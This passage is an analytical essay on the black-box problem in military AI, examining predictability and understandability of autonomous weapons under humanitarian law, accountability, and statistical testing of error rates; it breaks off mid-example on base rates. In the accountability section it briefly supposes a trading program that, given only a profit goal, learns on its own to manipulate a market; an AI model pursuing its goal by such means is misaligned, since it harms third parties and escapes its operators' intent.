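# The black-box problem in military AI: predictability and understandability requirements for autonomous weapons

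## Black-box weapons and what has to be judged about them

The black-box problem in military AI is the difficulty of judging a weapon when people can observe its software's inputs and outputs but cannot follow why the inputs led to the outputs. It arises mainly with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers to fit examples, instead of a programmer writing rules. The people who must judge such weapons include the engineers who test them, the lawyers who examine whether they would be lawful, and the commanders who order their use. Diplomats discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

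Under most proposals for dealing with the problem, a weapon should be predictable, so that people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable, so that they can grasp why it does it. A 2020 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set out what these words could mean for a weapon. States still disagree about them. In September 2026, the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability dropped out of the text of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017.

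### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly these words, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold much the same view, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026). A weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator is watching and can stop the attack, as long as it does not need the operator in order to fire.

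This definition does not require AI. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmitters), all of which armed forces have had for decades. They think the definition is useful for stating basic norms but too broad for almost everything else; read literally, it would cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them tailored messages. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly criticizes existing treaties for not distinguishing conventional autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI, which it argues need their own rules. A weapon can be autonomous without being opaque, and vice versa.

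A remotely piloted drone may hold its height or fly a route by itself, but a person watching its video chooses the target and commands the shot. Advisory software is even further removed from firing. It puts a box on a screen or a mark on a map, and a person decides what to do next.

The same software can sit on either side of this line. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security service with an opaque object recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and the mistake ends there. Then they put that recogniser into an autonomous weapon. Now the mistake leads to an attack, possibly out of radio range, where nobody can call it off. The recogniser is no more opaque than before, but the check between its output and the shot has gone. (The check may not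 have been worth much. Wood and Rebera also note that a human supervisor can be too slow to intervene, or too ready to believe the machine.)

### From a pressure plate to a neural network

A weapon can be easy to understand and still be indiscriminate. A pressure mine is about as easy to understand as a weapon can be. When a wheel presses on its plate with a load greater than the strength of a spring, the plate moves far enough to release a striker, which hits a detonator and sets off the main charge. Anyone who knows the strength of the spring can work out which loads will fire the mine, and can also see that a school bus will set it off as well as an army lorry.

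A radar-triggered gun follows more steps of the same kind. A ship's gun might fire at anything closer than 5 kilometres, faster than 200 metres per second and on course to pass within 50 metres of the ship (the figures are invented). The radar measures an object's position several times. The software uses the changes in position to calculate speed and direction, projects the object's path, and compares its distance, speed and predicted closest approach with the three limits. If all three conditions hold, the gun turns and fires. If it shoots at a friendly aircraft, an investigator can compare the logged numbers with the limits to see why it fired. The crew can also be confident in advance that a helicopter flying at 70 metres per second will not set off the gun, provided the radar measures its speed correctly.

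A neural network that recognises vehicles also runs on arithmetic, only far more of it. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels enters as about 1.2 million numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs *x* by stored numbers called weights, *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

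The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers, until a few numbers remain. One of them might be a score between 0 and 1 for "armoured vehicle". Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs labelled pictures through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the scores are mostly right.

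An engineer with access to the network can log every multiplication, but the log does not explain why the network produced a particular output. Generally no single weight represents a gun barrel or a set of tracks. If a tractor scores 0.93, that number results from a vast number of small contributions, none of which is a rule that someone could identify as mistaken and rewrite.

A tester who tries the ship's gun just below and just above 200 metres per second learns something about how it handles all speeds, because the rule is a single limit. But two correct answers from a network don't guarantee a correct answer on a third picture, even one that looks to a person like a blend of the first two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes how small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, typically with no formal theory to guarantee how the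 model will behave.

Not all AI is a black box. Wood and Rebera leave out symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules, and some small trained models, which a person may be able to read through.

### Four sources of opacity

Secrecy, a user's lack of training and the interaction of several systems can make a weapon's behaviour just as hard to understand as the complexity of its model can, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

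On complexity, Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it given enough time, but it has too many weights and connections for anyone to work through in practice. Frequent retraining makes this worse, because a new version may replace the model before reviewers have finished with the old one. A model is opaque in principle when no one, including its developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" is perhaps a little strong, since one of the causes they list is that the governing mathematics is not yet known, which could change. That possibility makes little difference to a reviewer who has to complete an assessment this year.

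Secrecy can also make a comprehensible system opaque. A manufacturer may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets, and a military may classify them so that an adversary cannot learn how to fool the weapon. The people who built the system can then see much more of it than the officer who uses it or the foreign government that worries about it. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity for those given access, but not the kind caused by complexity. People often use the word "transparency" without distinguishing the two. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, finds that people use the word to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

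A weapon can be opaque to a user who lacks training. Jenna Burrell called this "technical illiteracy" in a 2016 paper on which Wood and Rebera draw. The engineer of the ship's gun understands its three limits, but a sailor who hasn't been told about them does not. A course would help the sailor, but it would help less with a neural network because the instructor can't explain the network's reasons either. The course could still cover the conditions in which the network tends to go wrong.

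People who understand each system separately can still fail to predict how the systems will interact. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that hidden interactions among the parts of a weapon, and between the weapon and other systems, can create unintended feedback loops. They think these effects may be more likely where machine learning is involved. Suppose two munitions share camera data, and each lowers its threshold for attack when the other reports a possible target. A weak detection by one lowers the threshold of the other, whose report then lowers the threshold of the first. Both may end up attacking an object that neither would have attacked alone, and testing each munition separately would not reveal this.

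### The UNIDIR study and its terms

UNIDIR, a voluntarily funded autonomous institute within the United Nations, had been studying autonomy in weapons since 2013. It published *The Black Box, Unlocked* on 22 September 2020, during a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study, had founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in the United States. Diplomats were already calling for predictable and understandable weapons but did not agree on what either word meant. According to UNIDIR's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the study was meant to clear up that ambiguity by "bridging the science with the policy".

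In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asks what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable, what part these properties play in developing, using and assessing military AI, how much of each is appropriate in a given use, and how to assure that level. He proposes that governments and researchers agree on common terms, look at civilian work on the same problem, study what determines the appropriate level, develop standard measures, and find out whether training and testing can do what people expect of them. The study describes a black box in the usual way, as a system "for which we know the inputs and outputs but can't see the process" in between (quoted in Wood, 2026, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*).

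Predictability has two senses in the study. Technical predictability is how consistently a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's specific actions in a given setting. The ship's gun would be technically predictable if it shot down missiles at sea as often as it did on the range, but its crew might still be unable to tell which of four approaching objects it would engage first, or when.

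Technical predictability is also easy to confuse with reliability, which is how often a system does its task without failure under stated conditions. A recogniser that misses three tanks in ten both in trials and in battle is not very reliable, but its technical predictability is excellent, so a commander can plan around it. It is much more dangerous to rely on one that misses one in a hundred in trials but half of them in battle. UNIDIR (2021), in its summary of a later study called *Known Unknowns*, attributes such drops to the conditions of conflict, which is harsh and changeable and involves people trying to deceive the sensors. The data a weapon collects may therefore not match the data its developers used, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift. The summary adds that some of the resulting failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

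Understandability is how far a given person can grasp how a system works and why it acts as it does. Spazian and colleagues, summarising the 2020 study, stress that predictability and understandability are not fixed or universally measurable, and that both depend on who is trying to understand the system and where it operates. They also describe autonomous weapons as inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable, which seems too sweeping, since anyone can quickly learn how a mine works. There is also more than one kind of understanding. Wood observes that a tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle without being able to name the cause, while an engineer who knows the design thoroughly can lack that sense.

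Two related terms, explainability and traceability, come up often. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give people reasons for its outputs. An explanation may not produce understanding, for instance if it is wrong or the reader cannot use it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, design choices and steps led to an output. The network's log of multiplications makes much of this reconstruction possible but gives people almost no understanding of the output.

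### What is in the field

It is hard to establish how much machine learning is already used to select targets in war. The best-documented case is Habsora, or "the Gospel", an AI system that produces targets for people to act on and carries no weapon of its own. At the end of 2023, several news outlets reported that Israel was widely using it to identify targets in Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) reports that Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of sites they could target there above an earlier 50 a year.

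There is much less public information about weapons that use a trained network to select a target and then attack it. Footage of a strike does not show whether the weapon chose its own target, because a drone that keeps tracking a vehicle its operator picked looks the same, in the last seconds of flight, as one that picked the vehicle itself. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what model is on board, what data its developers used, and which mode the crew had switched on. Makers and armed forces have reasons to keep these details secret.

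Official statements are less helpful than they could be because they depend on definitions. In its 2017 military doctrine, the United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and on that basis declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was meant to serve a political aim. In its 2022 doctrine, the United Kingdom softened the definition but still denied having any armed autonomous aircraft. Under the broad definition, any state with a missile interceptor that can fire unaided has an autonomous weapon, whether or not the interceptor uses a neural network.

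### A munition that searches for armoured vehicles

A hypothetical weapon makes the questions more concrete. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some real loitering munitions need an operator to choose the target, but this one chooses its own.

The crew marks a 4-by-4-kilometre square on a map, sets a 30-minute limit and launches the munition. Its daylight camera photographs the ground in the square, and a neural network gives every vehicle-like object a score between 0 and 1 for "armoured vehicle". If an object scores 0.90 or more in ten consecutive pictures, the munition dives at it. If no object reaches that threshold within 30 minutes, the munition disarms itself and crashes at a point the crew chose beforehand. The crew can cancel an attack by radio, but hills or jamming can cut the link.

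The developers trained the network on 200,000 labelled photographs, most of them from open, dry country in summer. They fixed its weights before delivery, so it does not keep learning in the field. The example makes this generous assumption because Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that changed its own program during use could almost certainly not undergo the testing that armed forces must complete before they field it. A score of 0.90 is the output of the network's last layer, not a 90 per cent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle. Only testing can show how often objects with that score are armoured vehicles.

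Testers therefore have to find out how often the munition attacks real armoured vehicles and how often it attacks tractors, buses or ambulances, and whether those rates hold in snow, in dust, in a town, or against tanks under netting. They cannot try every combination, so they also have to decide when they have tried enough.

Legal reviewers must instead determine whether the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places this duty on the states that have joined the protocol. For a munition meant to attack armoured vehicles, reviewers must judge whether a crew can direct it at those vehicles when nobody can explain why it scores one object at 0.93 and another at 0.41, and whether good test results are enough without such an explanation. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) begins its list of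 ten questions with a more general one, asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating if its outcome cannot be explained.

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision, says that human users are responsible for using a weapon appropriately in the specific context, and argues that without sufficient understanding of the system they lose the ability to predict what it will do. The commander of this crew has to know what the network is liable to treat as an armoured vehicle, which such objects are likely to be inside those sixteen square kilometres during the next half hour, and whether any of them belong to civilians. Because the link may fail a minute after launch, the commander also has to decide beforehand whether to accept whatever the munition then does.

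## Why law, command and responsibility call for predictable and understandable weapons

A commander who launches a loitering munition has to judge the attack before anyone knows what the weapon will hit. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, makes the people who plan an attack responsible for this judgement, and most of its tests concern what they expect to happen. Military planning and legal blame also depend on foresight, so there are good reasons to want a predictable weapon. The case for an understandable weapon is more uneven, and it is strongest after something has gone wrong.

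### What the law requires people to foresee

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, the treaty that also contains the duty of legal review. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

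A soldier with a rifle applies these rules to a target in view, while the munition's crew has only a square on a map. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and helps to develop IHL. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, it concludes from this difference that users must assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, much as several rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, but on any view it is hard to avoid assessing the strikes at activation, because a person may have no later chance to apply the rules.

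To comply with the rule of distinction, the crew has to predict what will trigger the weapon. Article 52 defines a military objective partly by the advantage that its destruction offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry taking soldiers to the front qualifies only while it does so, and it may be carrying civilian goods again by the time the munition finds it. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Even then, the crew has to consider exceptions, because Article 21 protects medical vehicles and some ambulances have armour. The network could correctly give a protected ambulance a score of 0.95 for "armoured vehicle".

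Proportionality requires prediction. Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated", and Article 57 repeats both expressions. Planners have to estimate who will be near the target and what damage will follow, including foreseeable later effects such as the loss of power at a hospital. With the munition, all of this depends on where and when it dives. Suppose the crew expects to find a tank in one of four places, all equally likely. Three are empty fields, and the fourth is beside a clinic where twelve people are queuing. The strike would endanger three civilians on average, which a planner might accept for a tank. But on the ICRC's reading, every possible strike has to be lawful, including the one beside the clinic, so the crew could not rely on the average and would have to redraw the square.

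To make this comparison, planners must also forecast the military advantage. In the ICRC's view, they may consider several strikes together only when the strikes belong to one larger attack, such as when loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise, the advantage expected from each strike must justify the harm it does.

Article 57, on precautions, requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They cannot tell whether the munition or a remotely piloted drone would hurt fewer people without an estimate for each. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Some understanding of the weapon helps here, because a crew that knows the network tends to confuse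 combine harvesters with tanks can watch for that mistake. The ICRC adds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not fulfil the duty by itself. If another available weapon would allow a warning or a last-minute human check, the attacker may have to use that one.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disputes that people must do this forecasting. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement, and that weapons may one day carry out the analysis as well as people or better. This view fits poorly with the text of the article, which places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that most naturally means people. Even if Jensen is right, someone still has to decide to send the weapon out, and needs grounds for believing that its analysis will be sound where and when it is used. His argument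 therefore weakens the demand that a person follow the reasoning behind each choice of target, but it does not reduce the need for predictability.

### The ICRC's case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC has called since 2021 for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. In essence, ICRC (2021) and the later position paper argue as follows:

1. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, in the normal or expected circumstances of use.
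2. Users can direct a weapon and limit its effects only if they can reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike.
3. With some autonomous weapons they cannot do so, because they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's functioning and effects.
4. Those weapons are therefore already unlawful, and an express ban would make it clearer which weapons they are.

The ICRC's later paper compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It applies the same reasoning to a weapon that is lawful in itself but whose effects the user cannot foresee in a particular place. The munition might therefore be acceptable over an empty desert but not over farmland.

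The first premise is customary law and is little disputed. The second is also convincing, although predictability alone does not make a weapon lawful. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), a study of opaque AI and IHL, gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system used in the Yugoslav Wars. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded it as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. That inaccuracy was foreseeable, so a weapon can be predictable and still be indiscriminate.

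The third premise is the most open to doubt. In 2021 the ICRC wrote that machine learning makes a weapon's functioning extremely difficult to understand "and, therefore, to predict and explain". But something that is hard to understand is not always hard to predict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, knowing roughly what it would do, before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Enough testing in the right conditions might similarly let people predict the behaviour of a weapon that they cannot explain.

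The ICRC's standard of understanding is also more modest than it first appears. In its later paper, it asks that users be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which requires knowing how the sensors work, what the target profile is, and what effects and errors to expect in the circumstances. A crew could learn all of that about the munition without anyone interpreting the network's weights. The ICRC does list machine learning among the likely sources of unpredictable effects, but its argument is more persuasive for weapons that go on learning after activation, and for swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways, than for a network with frozen weights. It objects to swarms partly because people can describe their performance only in probabilities. This can't be the whole objection, because gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given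 spot. Gunners, however, have good reason to think the probabilities from the firing range will hold elsewhere.

The wording is also ambiguous. The proposed ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain, while other passages have "or". Read strictly, a weapon fails the "and" test if it lacks any one of the three qualities, but fails the "or" test only if it lacks all three. A predictable but inexplicable weapon would therefore fail only the "and" test. The ICRC probably intends no difference, but a treaty would have to settle the point. By contrast, the draft text that the ICRC endorsed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and dealt with predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in a separate provision.

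Several governments worry that language of this kind could require the impossible. At the September 2026 session of the Group of Governmental Experts, Singapore asked to keep the word "anticipated" in the draft because the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Singapore is right about the law. As Kwik and Van Engers note, IHL does not penalise people who acted reasonably and in good faith but were unlucky or mistaken, and no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate. This does little to weaken the ICRC's argument, however, because the ICRC asks only for reasonable certainty. Its delegate told the same session that the law requires control over a weapon's effects and not necessarily over the weapon itself. Canada suggested "effects that can be reasonably anticipated", and the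 United Kingdom likewise based its view on the judgements about expected effects in Article 57. These delegations all accept that users must anticipate effects. Their disagreement is mostly about how confident users must be and how they should reach that confidence.

Reasonable anticipation still has to rest on something. Suppose trials show that the munition mistakes one tractor in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle, and that there are 40 tractors in the square. If it examines all of them and its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one is

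1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. If the error rate in snow is really 20 in 1,000, the chance becomes

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 per cent. A commander who has seen only the results of summer trials cannot know which figure applies. The assumption of independence is doubtful as well, since 40 tractors of the same make may all fool the network or all leave it unmoved. Knowing what the network responds to would help to tell which, and in this way understanding can improve a forecast that began with test results alone.

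### What a commander can plan around

The actions in a military plan depend on one another. An infantry company crosses a road at noon because its commander expects the munition to have destroyed the tank that covers the crossing. If nobody can anticipate when or where the munition will strike, the commander must plan as though the tank were still there. The company's own armoured vehicles must also stay out of the square for the full half hour, in case the munition attacks them. The munition may then not be worth launching. This argument most directly supports operational predictability, and it gives armed forces a reason to want it that is unrelated to protecting civilians. The ICRC noted in 2021 that states recognise the need for predictability for practical military reasons as well as legal ones.

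Commanders do not want the enemy to predict a weapon's behaviour. Designers may build in some randomness, or let the system keep learning in the field, so that an opponent cannot exploit a fixed pattern. Kwik and Van Engers point out that both measures make the system harder to predict, and it would be harder for its own side to predict too. Removing the randomness or freezing the model makes the system somewhat less versatile.

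A commander also has to decide how far to trust the weapon. Suppose the munition's recogniser is right 95% of the time in open country and 60% of the time in villages, and six out of seven trials took place in open country. Its overall score is then 90%. A commander who knows only that number will trust the munition slightly too little in open country and far too much in a village. Too little trust is also a problem. Kwik and Van Engers observe that users who doubt a system either second-guess it, which brings its speed and accuracy back to human levels, or refuse to use it. They want trust to come from a mature knowledge of how the system works and its limits.

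Their example of what happens without such knowledge is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that a main contributor was a failure to look properly for the system's weaknesses during design. The operators therefore did not know about them and could not guard against them. A short list of the conditions in which the Patriot was liable to go wrong might have helped those crews more than a full account of its software. Kwik and Van Engers similarly do not expect commanders to audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. They think it would probably be enough for commanders to know how changes in the surroundings and in their own instructions affect the weapon's behaviour.

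Commanders need to know when a weapon is likely to fail, but they do not need to understand its inner workings. Users of conventional munitions seldom do. A pilot who drops a laser-guided bomb probably could not describe the electronics in its seeker. But as the ICRC points out, the user has to know that one bomb follows a laser, which smoke can block, and that another relies on GPS, which an enemy can spoof. This basic knowledge covers some of the main ways in which the bombs fail, and an engineer can work out many of the others from the design. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, so its weaknesses have to be found mainly through trials, which may miss some that no one suspects.

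Civilian standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already set stringent requirements for predictability and reliability, as the ICRC (2019) reminded the Group of Governmental Experts.

### The comparison with human minds

Commanders also rely on soldiers, whose minds nobody can inspect. Soldiers often have to judge by intuition whether an approaching civilian is a threat, or whether an attack would kill too many people. Kwik and Van Engers compare this kind of knowledge to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. A soldier who explains a decision afterwards may be sincere but wrong about what caused it. It seems odd to require more transparency from a neural network than from the soldiers whom armies may lawfully send into battle.

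People are much easier to predict than to inspect. A commander sees the world roughly as the soldiers do, has trained with them, and knows how fear and lack of sleep affect their judgement. A tired soldier may mistake a tractor for a tank at dusk, but is unlikely to do so at noon from 50 metres away because of a patch of mud on the roof. A neural network might, and the commander's experience with people gives no warning of it. Soldiers can also tell when an order no longer makes sense. A soldier who finds the tank parked beside a clinic can radio back for instructions, whereas an autonomous munition would still attack.

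The ICRC replies that the right comparison is between humans who use autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen and humans who use other weapons against targets they have, rather than between humans and autonomous weapons. This seems right as a matter of law, since IHL binds people, not machines. But the ICRC also says that autonomous weapons make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. That is partly an empirical claim, and its 2021 paper gives no figures for it. Supporters of automation expect the reverse, because a machine does not panic or take revenge. If trials showed that people using the munition hit fewer civilians in a certain setting than people using artillery, that would be a serious argument for using it there. That argument would also depend on predictability, because it assumes that the error rate in the trials will hold in the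 field.

The comparison with soldiers does weaken the case for understandability. Law and command have always relied on training, observed behaviour and the threat of punishment, without access to the workings of a soldier's brain. Of these, only observed behaviour has a close equivalent for a weapon, so they must rely on it more for weapons than for soldiers.

### Whether opacity leaves nobody responsible

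If the munition destroys a bus full of passengers, its crew may say that nobody could have known. Miklai, in *Black Box paradox*, an undated commentary, maintains that a "profound accountability gap" opens when nobody can reconstruct why a system selected its target. One common way to reach that conclusion is this:

1. The law blames people only for results that they foresaw or should have foreseen.
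2. Nobody can foresee what an opaque weapon will do.
3. So when an opaque weapon does something terrible, nobody is to blame.

The first premise is broadly correct for criminal law. Kwik and Van Engers cite Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, under which a defendant must have known that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A less strict standard, *dolus eventualis*, covers someone who is aware of a risk and accepts it. Foreseeability also matters for causation. If a gust of wind carries a missile into a block of flats, the person who launched it is treated in most legal systems as having caused the deaths only if a reasonable person could have foreseen such a result.

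A case from finance shows how opacity might protect someone. In *US v. Coscia* (2017), an American appeals court held that a trader had intended to manipulate a market with an automated trading program, relying heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for a program that would do this. Yavar Bathaee, a legal scholar whom Kwik and Van Engers discuss, strongly doubts that the trader could have been convicted without that evidence. A program given only the goal of maximising profit might have learned to manipulate the market by itself. Kwik and Van Engers fear that highly opaque weapons could similarly shield their users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

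The second premise is too strong, because people can know that a weapon makes mistakes without knowing why. A commander might read that the munition misidentifies 20 in every 1,000 tractors in snow, and launch it over snowy farmland anyway. Nobody could explain a particular error, but the commander would have known of the risk and accepted it. A prosecution under the Rome Statute might still fail, since a 55 per cent chance of a mistake hardly amounts to knowing that one "will occur". That would be a real gap in accountability, but it would result from the high standard of knowledge, so a completely transparent weapon with the same error rate would leave the same gap.

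Suppose the commander launches without asking for any test results. Kwik and Van Engers think that even *dolus eventualis* cannot be established if the user "operates in complete obscurity", but this is doubtful when the user knows how little they know. Someone who fires into a foggy street cannot say who is there but knows that somebody may be. The ICRC regards it as an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. On that view, the launch itself is wrong, and the crew's ignorance is part of the reason.

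The hardest case is one in which everyone took care. The testers were thorough and the commander stayed within the approved conditions, but the munition attacked the bus because of some combination of light, dust and paint that no trial had included. Probably no individual deserves punishment for this, just as none does when a well-made conventional missile malfunctions. The state may still bear responsibility if the attack broke international law. Opacity makes this case hard to tell from the others. If nobody can establish why the munition attacked the bus, a court may be unable to decide whether the cause was unusual light, a known fault that the manufacturer left out of its report, or a trick by the enemy. The gap in responsibility is therefore mainly a shortage of evidence, and it is narrower than Miklai suggests.

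Understandability and traceability matter most when investigating a strike, because a forecast no longer helps by then. The ICRC wants users to be able to explain why a weapon struck a particular person or object, so that courts can hold violators to account. States also have a duty to prevent violations from recurring, which is hard without finding the cause. The munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the pictures and scores survive only if it has already transmitted them. Even with a complete record, investigators may be unable to say what in the pictures led to the high score. Every other munition with the same network has the same fault, and until investigators identify it, withdrawing them all may be the safest course.

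## Testing how predictable a weapon is

Testers can estimate how often a weapon will make mistakes without knowing why it makes them. They show it scenes, record which objects it attacks, and count the mistakes, much as doctors in a drug trial count side effects they cannot explain. To do this properly, they first define the conditions in which crews will use the weapon and draw the test scenes from those conditions. They then use the count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and look for conditions in which the weapon fails.

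Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a single failed test proves little about a neural network, because researchers can apparently always find some picture that a given network gets wrong. Engineers also cannot correct the error by rewriting a rule, as they could with the ship's gun. Wiesbrock concludes that only statistics can show whether such a system is good enough.

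### Choosing the conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers design it for. For the munition, this might be dry, open country in daylight, from spring to autumn, with no more than light dust. Wiesbrock, who works for a German software-testing company, proposes dividing such a domain into classes (by weather, terrain or type of object, for example), estimating how often each class occurs, and drawing test cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock's main example is automatic trains.

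The proportions of different cases in a test can change the result a lot. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a user there would see 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have got the right figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real numbers. Combinatorial testing, a common method that tries combinations of features about equally often, has the same weakness. It is good at finding unusual cases, but its average result doesn't describe how the system would perform in any real place.

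An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss no more than one person in 100 million on the tracks. Its detector misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate but light-skinned people far less often, so with equal numbers of each it roughly meets the limit. Wiesbrock proposes proving the limit for each group separately. Testers of the munition would likewise want separate results for buses, ambulances and tractors, and each would need its own full set of trials.

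The signals and crossings on a railway can be counted, but nobody has a comparable count of the conditions a weapon will meet in battle next month. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which covers command software rather than weapons, observes that engineers can largely list weather, road types and speeds for a driverless car in advance, while conditions in a contested military setting are hard to list. Testers can still declare a limited set of conditions and claim results only for those. Wiesbrock adds, reasonably, that a rough estimate of the proportions is better than none. The commander must then judge whether the conditions at a particular place and time fall within those the testers declared.

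### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that each trial of the munition is a complete flight over a realistic mixture of vehicles, and that an error is a dive at anything other than an armoured vehicle. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* flights without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

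*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean flights, the testers can say only that the error rate is below 1%, and they need about 3,000 to say that it is below 0.1%. Even then they could be unlucky. A munition that really went wrong on one flight in 100 would get through 300 flights with a clean record about one time in 20.

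A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the munition dives at a tractor once in 3,000 flights, the testers can claim only that the error rate is below 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they would need roughly 1,700 more flights without another error.

Insisting on a perfect record is also hard on good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would still make at least one mistake in 3,000 flights about 78% of the time. To pass such a weapon reliably while still rejecting bad ones, testers need a larger sample. Wiesbrock gives the standard formula:

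*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and *p* is the rate the maker expects. α is the chance of rejecting a weapon that is as good as the maker expects, β is the chance of accepting one whose error rate is right at the limit, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. With a limit of 0.1%, an expected rate of 0.05% and a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, both *z* values are 1.645 and the test needs about 31,500 flights. At half an hour each, that is nearly two years of continuous flying. No one is likely to do this with real munitions, so most of the evidence will have to come from recorded pictures or simulation.

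The count also applies only to one version of the software. If the developers retrain the network, the old flights are evidence about a network the weapon no longer uses.

### Few tanks among many cars

A low error rate can still produce many wrongful attacks when there are few real targets. Suppose a square contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are armoured and 990 are civilian. The network detects 95% of the armoured vehicles and gives a false alarm for 1% of the civilian ones (these are now rates per vehicle, not per flight). On average it flags

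10 × 0.95 = 9.5 armoured vehicles

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilian vehicles

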